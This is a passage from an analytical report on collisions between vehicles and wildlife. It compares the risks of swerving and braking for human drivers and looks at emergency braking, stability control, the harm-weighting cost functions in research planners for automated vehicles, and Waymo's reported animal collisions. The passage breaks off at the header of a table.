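Drivers seldom have time to sidestep an animal. *Measures to prevent and reduce the impact of collisions involving wildlife* (Grumert and Nusia, 2023), a review for Sweden's road research institute VTI, cites two studies which found that drivers had about 1.5 seconds on average between the animal entering the road and the collision. A sidestep takes 0.89 seconds, which leaves about 0.6 seconds to notice the animal, choose a direction and turn the wheel. Many people would need longer.

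In one of those studies, which used recordings from 3,000 instrumented American cars over three years, 84 percent of drivers braked, 40 percent of those who braked also steered, and 15 percent did nothing. About a third of all the drivers therefore steered. This is the closest figure we have to the share of drivers who swerve, which the hospital studies lacked. Using it in the formula for the Mayo Clinic's car patients would make swerving about six times as dangerous as not swerving. I wouldn't put much weight on that result, because the recordings cover crashes and near misses, so they probably omit people who steered past an animal without trouble, and a twitch of the wheel may count as steering.

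Drivers' own accounts are a little different. In 2026, Country News reported that one in five Australian drivers admitted they would swerve for an animal.

Ydenius and colleagues examined 47 deaths in Swedish moose collisions between 2005 and 2016. In 40 of them, investigators found no sign that the driver had braked, and 42 happened in darkness or twilight. Braking lowers the impact speed, so drivers who braked were more likely to survive and so be left out of the sample. Still, most of the drivers in the sample apparently did not choose between braking and steering, because they saw the moose too late or not at all.

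*Speed reduction effects over distance of animal-vehicle collision countermeasures*, by Jägerbrand, Antonson and Ahlström, describes a simulator experiment in which 25 people aged 30 to 50 each drove eight 9-kilometre stretches of misty rural road with a 90 km/h limit. The researchers varied whether drivers encountered a moose warning sign, a radio message about a moose nearby, a speed camera, a wildlife fence, dense forest or a moose. The radio message cut speeds by 8 km/h, and the effect lasted for more than 2 kilometres. The sign cut them by 1.5 km/h, and the effect had faded a kilometre later.

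*Experiencing moose and landscape while driving*, by Antonson, Jägerbrand and Ahlström, reports that drivers slowed earlier and more for a moose when there was no fence. A fence apparently made them less careful. That could be a mistake, since 8 of the 47 Swedish deaths happened on roads where the moose fence was damaged or had gaps.

The moose in this simulator was a still photograph at the roadside, so the experiment measured how people slow down for an animal they can see, not whether they swerve when one runs out. Evidence on emergencies comes mostly from simulations of a car ahead that brakes suddenly. According to *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, drivers braked without steering in 15 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the study, and steered without braking in 0 to 15 percent. The paper also cites a finding that the closer drivers are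 to the vehicle ahead, the harder they brake and the less they try to steer. This is roughly the opposite of what they need to do, since a driver who is too close to stop can avoid the crash only by steering. Drivers may brake out of caution or simply by reflex.

Simulators reproduce some behaviour seen on real roads. *Using Driving Simulators to Expand Moose Perception Data* (2007) repeated an on-road study of night driving and confirmed that a moose's position affects how soon people notice it. But a simulated collision can't hurt anyone, and volunteers in a moose experiment may well be expecting moose.

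### Emergency brakes and animals

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver hasn't reacted enough. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that nearly all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds in the United States now have it. But manufacturers have designed these systems mainly to respond to vehicles and people. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that a federal rule requiring stronger versions will cover vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph and pedestrians at up to 45 mph. In November 2026, the government proposed moving the rule's deadline from 2029 to 2031.

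The German motoring club ADAC tested two production cars, a VW T-Cross and a Mitsubishi Eclipse Cross, on a track where a dummy wild boar crossed in front of them. Auto-Medienportal reports that neither car's system prevented the impact, though in some runs the systems warned the driver and helped with the braking. Two cars are a small sample, but such systems also struggle with the people they are built to detect. In an ADAC test of six current models, emergency brakes had trouble at night with pedestrians in reflective clothing, according to Autohaus' *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten*. In track tests reported in *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2025), two systems barely slowed for a bicycle when approaching it from behind at night on low beams.

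Ydenius and colleagues estimate that a system that did recognise moose and brake for them could have saved 18 of the 47 people killed, or about 40 percent. They first drove five cars into a moose dummy at 70 km/h. The dummy never entered the cabin, but the space left between the driver's head and the front edge of the roof ranged from 2 centimetres in a Volvo V70 to 26 in a Hyundai Santa Fe. They took 70 km/h as the highest survivable impact speed. They then re-examined the 47 deaths, assuming each car had a sensor that could detect a moose in the dark at 60 metres and brake for one second before impact. On a dry road, one second of braking at 0.9 g lowers a car's speed by about 32 km/h. With this braking, the number of impacts at or below 70 km/h rose from 3 to 21.

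That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic. In about a quarter of the real crashes the moose ended up partly or wholly inside the car, which never happened with the dummy, and a margin of 2 centimetres leaves little room for error. The sensor is also hypothetical. But the calculation allows only one second of braking, and a vehicle that detected the moose sooner could brake for longer. Grumert and Nusia cite an American estimate that existing systems could mitigate between 4 and 38 percent of fatal animal collisions in good weather and daylight, a wide range that reflects how much depends on the assumptions.

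An automated vehicle must judge an animal's distance as well as recognise it. In 2017, Volvo found in Australia that kangaroos confused its large-animal detection, which it had developed using moose. According to The Drive, the system estimated an animal's distance from the point where its feet seemed to touch the road. This works for a moose, whose feet stay near the ground, but when a kangaroo is in the air, its feet appear against a more distant piece of road. With a camera 1.3 metres above the road, a kangaroo 30 metres away whose feet are half a metre up appears to be 49 metres away until it lands. A planner using the 49-metre estimate would have no reason to brake hard.

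Sensors that measure distance directly, such as radar and lidar (which times reflected laser light), avoid this error, but it still shows the risk of testing with only one species. World Economic Forum (2017) put Australian road accidents involving kangaroos at 20,000 a year. Zheng (2026), in *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, writes that Tesla's driver-supervised system is already on public roads there and that Waymo is exploring a service. Toyota's *Animal Pre-Collision System PCS Test Scenarios* describes work with Virginia Tech on a standard test for animal-detecting brakes. The researchers collected thousands of radar and lidar measurements of deer for the test.

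### Stability control

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, and brakes individual wheels to correct any difference. It helps most in the second half of a swerve, when the driver steers back. Sweden's moose test checks how a car handles this movement. *Modules and Techniques for Motion Planning* describes the test as dodging one obstacle in the car's own lane and then another in the next lane. In 1997 a Mercedes A-Class rolled over in such a test, and Mercedes responded by fitting stability control as standard.

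In 2007 NHTSA, the US road safety agency, made stability control compulsory, with full effect for new cars from September 2011. It estimated that the technology would prevent 34 percent of single-vehicle crashes in passenger cars and 59 percent in SUVs. It also estimated that stability control would prevent 71 percent of the rollovers in those crashes for passenger cars and 84 percent for SUVs.

Most of the evidence on swerving injuries predates the widespread use of stability control. The Mayo Clinic's patients were hurt between 1997 and 2006, when few cars had it. If stability control had prevented a third of their swerve crashes and none of the direct hits, the share of car patients who had swerved would have dropped from 75 to 67 percent, and every estimate of the relative danger of swerving based on those data would be a third lower. The correction could be larger, because the 34 percent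 is an average that includes drivers who fell asleep and drifted off the road, whom stability control helps much less.

New Jersey's crash data suggest that swerving is safer only if fewer than one in six swerves would end in a crash. Stability control doesn't change this threshold, which depends on how badly people are hurt once they hit something. It does make a swerve less likely to end in a crash, so an old estimate of that probability is too high for a modern car, at least on dry roads with space beside them. The system can't create grip on ice or detect an oncoming truck.

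### What carries over to a machine

The physics of tire grip and the results of crash tests apply to any car, but findings about how people notice hazards, hesitate and overcorrect mostly don't apply to an automated driving system.

Reaction time makes the largest difference. If an animal appears 30 metres ahead of a car doing 80 km/h on a dry road, a driver who takes a second to react has less than 8 metres left. Braking lowers the impact speed only to 69 km/h, and there is no room to steer. A machine that starts braking after 0.2 seconds hits the animal at 33 km/h. It could instead make the 2-metre sidestep with about 6 metres to spare.

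An automated vehicle that reacts quickly also doesn't have to decide immediately whether to swerve. In the deer scenario, it could brake hard in a straight line for about one second, slow from 65 to 49 mph, and still have room to release the brakes and steer around the deer. During that second, the deer may run off or its direction may become clear. Braking and staying in lane is therefore a good first response for an automated vehicle too, but the vehicle can reconsider it. Most human drivers can't, because they use up that second reacting.

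A machine can keep track of the next lane and also plan its return to its own lane before it starts to swerve. Consumer Reports' *How to Avoid Collisions With Deer This Fall* warns that swerving can confuse the animal about which way to go, and this is a reason against swerving for machines too. An automated system can predict what a frightened deer will do no better than a person can, and at first it may well do worse than someone who has lived among deer for years.

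These results show that a ban on swerving for human drivers is weak evidence for the same ban in automated vehicles. They don't show that current automated driving systems swerve well. Developers would have to demonstrate an advantage over human drivers in tests with animals on a track, at night and on wet roads.

### Slowing down beforehand

The table returns to the deer 150 feet ahead, with braking at 7 m/s², and changes only the speed.

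| Speed when the deer appears | Impact speed if braking starts at once | Impact speed after a one-second delay | Extra time per mile compared with 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph | 32 mph | 55 mph | none |
| 60 mph | 20 mph | 48 mph | 5 seconds |
| 56 mph | stops | 41 mph | 9 seconds |
| 50 mph | stops | 29 mph | 17 seconds |
| 45 mph | stops | 15 mph | 25 seconds |

Slowing to 56 mph doesn't require a free lane or a prediction of what the deer will do. A vehicle that reacts instantly at 65 mph avoids collisions about as well as one that reacts after one second at 50 mph, so a company could use its system's quick reactions to shorten trips instead of hitting fewer animals.

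A sensible speed depends on how close trees or other cover are to the car's path. If a moose runs out at 15 km/h from trees 5 metres to the side, it is visible for 1.2 seconds before it reaches the path. A car that brakes instantly at 8 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at less than about 69 km/h. With trees 2 metres away, the limit is 28 km/h, which drivers would be unlikely to accept on a main road. In 13 of the 47 Swedish deaths, the clear view to the side was 5 metres or less. State Farm advises people to drive at a speed that lets them stop if an animal enters their headlights. An automated vehicle could follow that rule continuously, using its actual sensor range, but would still need to allow for animals that come from the side.

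People follow such advice poorly. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, had 49 people drive a half-hour simulated route with a reward for arriving on time, and none of them responded to the ordinary moose signs. Grumert and Nusia describe a Virginia study in which electronic deer warnings reduced average speeds by only 1.9 km/h, yet crews collected 51 percent fewer deer carcasses while the warnings were on. Such a small change in speed can hardly explain that drop. Drivers were probably watching the roadside more closely. An automated system that already monitors the roadside constantly would gain nothing from that, so it would have to slow down more than those drivers did to get a similar benefit.

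In a Swedish trial that Grumert and Nusia describe, one test car detected a decoy elk on a closed track and sent the decoy's position through a cloud service, which could then slow other cars as they approached.

Slowing everywhere would add a lot of travel time for each collision avoided. Consumer Reports cites State Farm's estimate that one driver in 40 hits an animal each year in West Virginia, the riskiest state. If each driver covers 12,000 miles a year, that is one collision per 480,000 miles. Driving that distance at 56 mph instead of 65 would take about 1,200 extra hours. Toyota's figures of 1.8 million deer collisions and $8.388 billion in costs a year give an average of about $4,660 per collision. Even if slowing prevented every collision, the savings would justify the extra time only for someone who valued an hour of travel at less than $4.

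But a study of more than 85,000 deer collisions in Denmark, also in Grumert and Nusia's review, found them highly predictable, with more at dusk and dawn, in May, October and November, and near woodland. If, for illustration, half of the collisions happened on 5 percent of the miles, slowing on just those miles would add about 120 hours of travel for each collision prevented, which would be worthwhile for anyone who valued an hour at less than $39. Counting the deer's life at $1,000 would raise that threshold to about $48. However, a car that drives far below the speed of traffic risks being hit from behind. Darkness adds to the case for slowing. Automotive Fleet's *Animal-Vehicle Collisions Increasing* (2009) reports that for each extra mile per hour of posted speed limit, the odds that a fatal animal crash happened in the dark rose by about 2.5 percent.

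## Planning algorithms that put numbers on harm

To choose between hitting a deer and steering around it, a planner has to put harm to people and harm to the animal on one scale. The simplest cost function that does this has two terms:

score = H + w × q

H is the expected harm to people, measured in this example as the expected number of human deaths. The symbol q is the chance that the animal dies, and w, the animal's harm weight, is the fraction of a human death that its death counts as. The planner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest score.

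### The break-even weight

If the planner has only two candidates, braking in its lane and swerving, they score equally when

H_brake + w × q_brake = H_swerve + w × q_swerve

Solving for w gives the break-even weight:

w* = (H_swerve − H_brake) / (q_brake − q_swerve)

The break-even weight is the extra danger to people from swerving divided by how much swerving improves the animal's chance of survival. A planner that gives the animal more than this weight swerves, and one that gives it less brakes.

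In the crash records, 210 deaths a year divided by 1.7 million insurance claims gives about 0.00012 human deaths per strike, or one in 8,100. No such figure exists for swerving, so this example assumes a risk of 0.001, or one human death per 1,000 swerves. It also assumes that the deer always dies if the car brakes and always survives if it swerves, which makes the denominator 1. The break-even weight is then 0.001 − 0.00012 = 0.00088, or about 1/1,100. A planner that used exactly this weight would accept one extra human death for about every 1,100 deer it saved.

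The 0.00012 figure is rough, but halving it would move the break-even weight only to 1/1,070, and doubling it only to 1/1,330. The assumed risk of swerving has a much larger effect. If one swerve in 100 killed someone, the break-even weight would be about 1/100.

The table varies the inputs. All its swerving risks are assumed, and its moose figure comes from Maine's rate of one death per 240 police-reported collisions.

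| Case | Human deaths per strike | Human deaths per swerve | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer, starting assumptions | 0.00012 | 0.001 | 1/1,100 |
| Deer, oncoming traffic | 0.00012 | 0.01 | 1/100 |
| Deer, swerving saves it only half the time | 0.00012 | 0.001 | 1/570 |
| Deer, adjacent lane empty | 0.00012 | 0.00002 | below zero |
| Moose | 0.0042 | 0.001 | below zero |
| Moose, oncoming traffic | 0.0042 | 0.01 | 1/170 |
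| Squirrel | 0 | 0.001 | 1/1,000 |
| Squirrel, adjacent lane empty | 0 | 0.00002 | 1/50,000 |

A break-even weight below zero means that swerving is safer for people than hitting the animal, so the planner should swerve even if it gives the animal no weight. The break-even weight is below zero for the deer when the next lane is empty. It is also below zero for the moose at the starting risk, and would be even if police heard of only half of Maine's moose collisions. For a squirrel with the next lane empty, a planner that counts the animal as 1/100,000 of a person stays in its lane, while one that counts it as 1/10,000 swerves.

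A planner that follows the human-first rule swerves only when the break-even weight is zero or less. It would therefore steer around the moose and, if there is an empty lane, the deer, but never the squirrel.

If deer tend to bolt into the car's new path, swerving is worse for both the people and the deer, so no weight on harm to the deer can make it the better choice.

Real planners compare many more than two candidates, and the extra options can change which one they choose. Suppose the car can also brake and shift a little within its lane, at a human risk of 0.0002, and that this saves the deer half the time. The planner then chooses plain braking if the deer counts for less than about 1/6,500 of a person, the shift if it counts for between that and 1/625, and the full swerve above 1/625. At 1/1,100, the earlier break-even weight between braking and swerving, it would now choose the shift,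 so leaving out the intermediate option makes the full swerve look better than it is.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that cars should brake by default, rather than swerve, when a crash is imminent. He is reviewing a book on self-driving dilemmas by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who he says lack an engineer's view of what cars can do. His default seems right when the car has no good estimate of the risk of swerving. As an absolute rule, it would kill about one more person, on the table's figures, for every 300 encounters with a moose that the car could have steered around.

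### Geisslinger's planner and its five principles

The published planners use more elaborate formulas than H + w × q. Most other work starts from the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in 2022 and 2023. It belongs to an earlier generation, but they released the code and explained the formulas more fully than most.

The planner generates many candidate trajectories. A neural network forecasts where each other road user will go, as a most likely path with a spread around it, and the planner converts the overlap between that forecast and its own path into a collision probability. It then needs a harm value. For a party A that collides with a party B, the harm depends mainly on how abruptly A's speed changes:

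Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. An S-shaped curve turns Δv and the place of impact into a number between 0 and 1, which approximates the chance of an injury rated serious or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted one curve for people in vehicles and another for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists, using the US government's sample of crash reports. They deliberately left out age and gender, and declined to rank death against lifelong disability.

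The formula works for any two masses, so it can handle the deer scene. If a 1,500-kilogram car brakes to 32 mph and hits a 70-kilogram deer, the car's speed changes by about 1.4 mph. In a head-on collision with a similar car, both travelling at 65 mph, each car's speed changes by 65 mph. The formula sensibly ranks the deer collision as much less severe. But for a 400-kilogram moose hit at 70 km/h, it gives a change of about 15 km/h, roughly what Ydenius and colleagues report for real moose crashes, and a planner would treat that as a minor collision. Moose kill people by crushing the roof and windshield, which a change of speed doesn't measure. To include large animals, this planner would need a separate harm model for them, or it would underrate the danger to its own passengers.

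The formula also leaves out the number of people in a vehicle, so an empty robotaxi counts as much as the same car with a family in it.

For each road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause at every moment of a trajectory, and keeps the largest product as that person's risk. It doesn't add the products, because the chances of hitting the same person now and half a second later overlap heavily. It then applies five principles.

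The first is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner rejects any trajectory that exceeds it unless every alternative is also invalid, in which case it ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate this with a car behind some cyclists, where overtaking exceeds the limit and the car waits. In the scene that Suryana and colleagues scored, which had no oncoming traffic, waiting ranked last. The scenes differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a hard limit and a weighted sum will often give different results, because in a weighted sum enough saved time can offset any amount of risk.

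The other four principles enter the cost function as terms with adjustable weights:

risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × inequality of risk + w_M × (worst harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility discount

The average covers all road users. The inequality term is the average difference in risk between each pair of them. The third term depends only on the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and is based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off. The exponent γ reduces it, so that a harm of 0.5 becomes about 0.03 at γ = 5. Taken literally, the term is of little use on a two-lane road, because nearly every trajectory has some tiny chance of a head-on collision and so nearly the same worst harm.

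The discount reduces the weight given to people who caused the danger. A pedestrian who breaks the traffic rules by running out in front of the car gets somewhat less weight, but never zero. Drivers of heavy vehicles also get slightly less weight, just because they bring so much mass onto the road. One purpose is to discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop.

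Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic scenes. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put about as much risk on the car as the selfish one and clearly less on other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore the highest risks, because the same collision hurts them more.

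The ethical planner did much more to reduce the quantity it was minimising than to reduce injuries in the simulated crashes. Total harm to people outside the car was about the same as with the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes, which is plausible. They gave all the principles equal weight, as an example, and left the responsibility discount out of the test because the simulated traffic could not react to the car.

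*Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) replaces the forecasting network in an earlier planner. Total recorded harm fell from 11.50 to 9.86 for the car (14 percent) and from 10.84 to 8.30 for third parties (23 percent). The new planner also gave more weight to total risk, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of better forecasts. Still, better forecasts can apparently reduce harm to everyone at once, which no change of weights is likely to do.

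### Objections to the principles

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised Geisslinger's planner in a short 2023 paper, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the criticism, the planner takes some of its principles out of context, and the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

The second charge is easy to confirm with the formulas. Suppose one trajectory gives each of two road users a 2 percent risk, and another gives one of them a 1 percent risk and the other none. The second trajectory has a lower average risk, 0.5 percent against 2 percent, but a higher inequality, 1 percent against zero. Leaving the other terms aside, if w_E is more than 1.5 times w_B, the planner chooses the first trajectory, which is worse for both road users. With equal weights it chooses the second. Whoever sets the weights can therefore avoid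 the defect, but has to know about it.

The criticism about context probably applies best to the worst-harm term. Rawls proposed his rule for the basic institutions of a society, which affect people for their whole lives, and it is not obvious that the rule should govern a choice between two ways of passing a truck.

Two further problems follow from how the terms scale. Because the planner averages risk over all road users, a cyclist's 1 percent risk adds 0.5 percent to the average in a scene with two road users and 0.05 percent in a scene with twenty. The terms for delay and discomfort don't shrink in the same way, so one person's safety weighs less against the passengers' time on a busy street than on a quiet one, at least until the risk reaches the maximum. The second problem is that the responsibility discount, as printed, is a plain sum, while the average risk it offsets is a sum divided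 by the number of road users. With ten people in the scene and a discount of 0.2 for a careless pedestrian, these two terms together would reward the planner for increasing that pedestrian's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues state that the design rules this out, so presumably the code divides both sums.

Suryana and colleagues report another criticism, that planners of this kind lack transparency about how their designers chose the principles, how the planners resolve conflicts between those principles and how the results relate to the law.

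There seems to be no direct reply to Kirchmair and Paulo, but two of the planner's three designers later outlined a different order of decisions with a co-author. In *A five-step ethical decision-making model for self-driving vehicles*, Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge first discard any trajectory that exceeds a threshold for overall risk, or that exposes someone to both a high collision probability and high harm. They then multiply each person's remaining risk by a "valence factor", which is highest for pedestrians, lower for cyclists and lowest for vehicles, and weigh total risk against inequality.

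Applying the thresholds first prevents small benefits to many people from justifying a very dangerous trajectory, but the conflict between total risk and equality returns in the last step. The valence factors may also count vulnerability twice, since a harm model like Geisslinger's already assigns a pedestrian more harm than a driver in the same collision. Poszler and colleagues do not specify what the car should do if every trajectory breaks a threshold, the situation people most want an answer for.

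None of these papers gives final numbers. Geisslinger and colleagues write that the weights and the maximum acceptable risk should come from a social consensus. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, a later paper from the same university, proposes using a risk-benefit analysis like the one regulators use for new medicines to help set the limit.

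### Risk from the other road user's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues (2026) argue that each possible collision has two risks, one from each road user's perspective, and that planners normally calculate only their own vehicle's. In an example similar to theirs, a car overtakes a truck through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The manoeuvre may look safe in the car's sensor data, which has tracked the truck throughout, but the truck driver hadn't seen the car and may feel in danger.

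For every other road user, the planner estimates the risk that the road user poses to the car and the risk that the car poses to the road user. It estimates both because they can differ in severity, as when the front of one car hits the driver's door of another, and in uncertainty, since each road user forecasts the other with different information. The planner estimates the second risk from the other person's point of view, so it has to guess how uncertain that person is about what the car will do next.

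Tolksdorf and colleagues claim that Geisslinger's planner accounts for none of these asymmetries. This seems too strong for severity, because the formula for Δv gives the lighter party the larger change of speed. They are right about uncertainty, because the planner uses only its own forecasts.

The selfish version of the planner minimises the car's side of these risks, the altruistic version minimises the other road users' side, and the collective version minimises the average of the two. Each also penalises straying from the car's intended path and speed. As the first part of this report describes, the collective version raised the car's risk a little and cut everyone else's by more. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran each scenario seven times, once with the selfish version and three times with each of the others, setting the other road users' uncertainty about the car to low, moderate and high.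 When turning left at a T-junction, the selfish car goes before the approaching traffic arrives, while the other two versions stop and let a car pass. At a merge, the collective car accelerates into a narrow gap if the other road users can predict it well, and drops back to a wider one if they can't.

In the T-junction scenarios, the collective car travelled almost as far as the selfish one, covering 51.7 to 52.0 metres on average against 52.3. The altruistic car covered as little as 46.4 metres. Surprisingly, it also ended up closer to other vehicles, 3.6 to 4.0 metres from the nearest one against 4.1 for the selfish car, perhaps because it spent more time waiting while traffic went past. It did not consistently reduce other people's risk more than the collective car did.

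Besides the fixed traffic, there are other reasons to discount the reported cuts in risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues measured risk with the same quantities that the planners minimise, so a planner that minimises the collective cost is likely to score well. Of the 683 scenarios, 547 are T-junction scenes, and only the 65 highway scenes are recordings of real traffic. The forecasting network also often predicted physically impossible movements, which the researchers had to replace with predictions from a simpler model.

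The second risk may also not be a risk in the same sense. The truck driver's uncertainty about where the car is makes a collision more likely only if the driver reacts badly, and the simulated drivers never react. Part of the reported cut in other people's risk may therefore be a reduction in their alarm, which has some value but would not appear in injury statistics.

The idea is still useful for animals, although none of these scenarios includes one. A deer can hardly predict what a car will do, so it is an extreme case of an uncertain road user. A planner of this kind that included the deer would slow down and leave a wide gap long before a collision became likely. The model suits an emergency swerve less well, because it assumes that other people's best guess about the car matches the car's actual plan. People in the oncoming lane do not expect a car to swerve around a deer, so the planner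 would underestimate the danger to them when it is greatest.

### Planners that learn the trade-off

In the planners so far, a person writes down the weights. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, instead train a driving agent by trial and error. They keep ordinary driving goals such as safety and efficiency in a reward and put risk in a separate cost, which multiplies collision probability by harm as Geisslinger's planner does. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while its total cost stays under a limit:

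maximise (reward) − λ × (cost − limit)

The training procedure adjusts λ automatically. λ rises when the agent exceeds the risk limit, which increases the penalty for risk, and falls when the agent is well under the limit. λ works as a harm weight, but the designers choose only the limit, and training sets λ to whatever value enforces it in the traffic the agent trains on. The same limit would probably produce a different λ in a city full of cyclists than on a motorway.

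Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so Li and Okhrin replay them to the agent more often than ordinary ones. They report that the agent reduced risk more than the baseline methods did and kept its driving performance. The results are probably better than they would be on a real street, because the agent predicts the paths of vehicles with a trained forecasting network but is given the paths that pedestrians and cyclists really took, with some random noise added. A real car wouldn't have that information, and pedestrians and cyclists, whom the method is meant to protect, are the hardest to predict.

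*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a module that learns from human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique developers use to make chatbots helpful. It has a utilitarian version, which minimises casualties, and a Kantian version, which must not use a person merely as a means, whatever the outcome. The stated aim is to learn ethics as people practise it, not as philosophers prescribe it. But the designers choose one of these two philosophical theories before the feedback begins, so the feedback can only refine their choice. People's judgements are also inconsistent, because they tend to favour minimising casualties in general but resist it when they or their families would be the casualties. The paper treats this inconsistency as a feature of human morality. A trained network will still settle on some answer in each case, and that answer may depend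 on whether the question placed the people giving feedback inside the car or outside it.

Another approach keeps the planner and adds a supervisor. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) uses separate functions for policymakers, drivers and vulnerable road users to score from 0 to 1 how well the car's behaviour fits each group's reasons, and tests the idea on overtaking. Suryana and colleagues use the same three perspectives and start comparing alternative trajectories when the score drops below 0.7. To stop designers from ignoring anyone, they multiply the total by a balance factor that falls as the weights become uneven and reaches zero if any party's weight is zero. But the factor depends only on the weights, so for any given set of weights it scales every trajectory's score equally. It can flag unfair weights, but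 it never changes which trajectory scores highest, except that a weight of zero makes them all tie.

Tesla provides the clearest sign that a company has adjusted training with animals in mind. According to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), Tesla says in the April release notes for its driver-supervised system that the system handles small animals better because training focused on harder examples and added "rewards for better proactive safety". Electrek lists this among the fixes for rare events that depend on searching the fleet's recordings.

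The note gives no numbers, and it's unclear what the reward is for. If it penalises hitting a squirrel, Tesla has raised w. If it rewards slowing down early when something small is near the road, Tesla may have left w alone and reduced q, the chance that the animal dies, in exchange for longer travel times. The two rewards could produce similar driving on an empty street but quite different driving with a truck close behind.

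### Where an animal would go in the formulas

None of the research planners above has a term for animals. The cost functions of Geisslinger, Tolksdorf, and Li and Okhrin include only road users and the car's own goals, the five-step model's categories extend no further than vehicles, and the parties in the supervision schemes are all people. So w is zero for each of these planners, and a squirrel in the road affects the car's plan only if another part of the system treats it as an obstacle.

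Treating the animal as one more road user would be worse. Tolksdorf's collective cost gives every party a weight of 1, so the planner would count a deer's risk of severe harm the same as a passenger's. That weight is about 1,100 times the break-even weight in the starting example. In Suryana's scheme, the balance factor is highest when all weights are equal, so a deer added as a fourth party would have an ideal weight of one quarter. These designs make sense for people, whom most of us think should count equally, but animals would need a separate weight. The five-step model has a natural place for one, as a fourth valence factor.

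nuPlan, the benchmark that labels animals as generic objects, does have something like a weight, though by accident, since hitting one object halves a planner's score. According to the documentation of nuplan-devkit, the software that runs the benchmark, hitting more than one object reduces it to zero, as hitting a pedestrian does. A car that hits a doe therefore loses half its score, and a car that hits a doe and her fawn does as badly as one that hits a child. The software also calculates the energy of each collision and displays it to the developer, but the energy doesn't enter the score.

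Adding w to a cost function takes one line of code, but estimating H and q for an animal is harder. The planner would need forecasts of how deer, dogs and kangaroos move, a harm model for collisions with heavy animals, and a classifier that can tell a moose from a cardboard box. Without these, the planner would mostly be applying a carefully chosen weight to bad estimates.

### What simulation can't measure

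All the results for research planners in this part come from simulation. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023), which developed Geisslinger's planner, announced that it would next test the software on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR.

Simulated traffic that follows a script doesn't react when the car brakes or swerves, for example to avoid a squirrel. This biases any comparison between braking and steering, in a direction that isn't obvious, because real drivers avoid many of the collisions that a script would let happen but cause others by overreacting. nuPlan's tests include a version in which other vehicles respond to the car, but pedestrians and objects still replay their recorded movements, so an animal in these tests can't be startled.

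The simulators also supply the planner with a list of nearby road users. On a real road, the vehicle may not detect a deer at the edge of the headlights, so even a planner that scores well in simulation may not account for it. For animals, detection is probably a greater weakness than planning.

Researchers choose scenarios for variety or danger rather than for how often they occur on the road, so a planner's average harm over 2,000 scenarios isn't its average over 2,000 hours of driving. If a planner reduces harm by 10 percent at T-junctions but increases it by 10 percent on rural roads at night, total deaths could rise or fall depending on where the fleet drives.

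The numbers of runs are also too small to measure the risks that matter. If a planner swerved around an animal 2,000 times in simulation without killing anyone, the true death rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, or 0.0015, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is more than the 0.001 assumed at the start, and twelve times the risk of hitting the deer. To show that swerving into an empty lane carries a risk below 0.00002, a company would need about 150,000 swerves without a death. A simulator can run that many quickly, but all of them would rest on the same assumptions about tyre grip, deer and other drivers, and more runs can't correct an error in those assumptions.

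## What robotaxi records show

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles on US public roads. Unlike simulations, these reports involve real animals on real streets. But they cover only collisions, so they leave out cases where a robotaxi brakes and a cat crosses safely.

The companies write the crash narratives themselves, and the public versions usually omit the street and exact day. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, part of a site that tracks robotaxi fleets, republishes the narratives one by one.

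### How many animals, over how many miles

The Independent's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco* (2025) reported at least 14 animal collisions involving Waymo vehicles from mid-2021 to early December 2025, with five animals killed. Its figures came from the San Francisco Chronicle, which used NHTSA data. Platform Aeronaut's list, which runs to July 2026, includes at least 18 such Waymo reports, four of them from 2026. Both counts may miss collisions filed under another category, since Waymo filed one of the 18 as a crash with an SUV. Platform Aeronaut also leaves out crashes that don't match vehicles it tracks.

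None of the 2026 reports lists a death, but two of them involve a deer and a raccoon hit at nearly 50 mph, and Waymo did not report what happened to either animal. The number of deaths is therefore probably above five by now.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At least three of the 18 collisions happened with a test driver aboard, and the mileage total excludes those trips. That leaves 15 reports, about one per 18 million miles. The rate seems to be falling, from one per 10 million miles through the end of 2024 (five reports in about 50 million miles) to one per 22 million since then (ten in about 221 million). But a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in eight, and NHTSA also narrowed the reporting rules in June 2025.

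### What the cars did

The table lists the 18 reports. The last column gives any evasive action that Waymo described before the impact.

| Place and month | Animal | Speed (mph) | Local time | Evasive action described |
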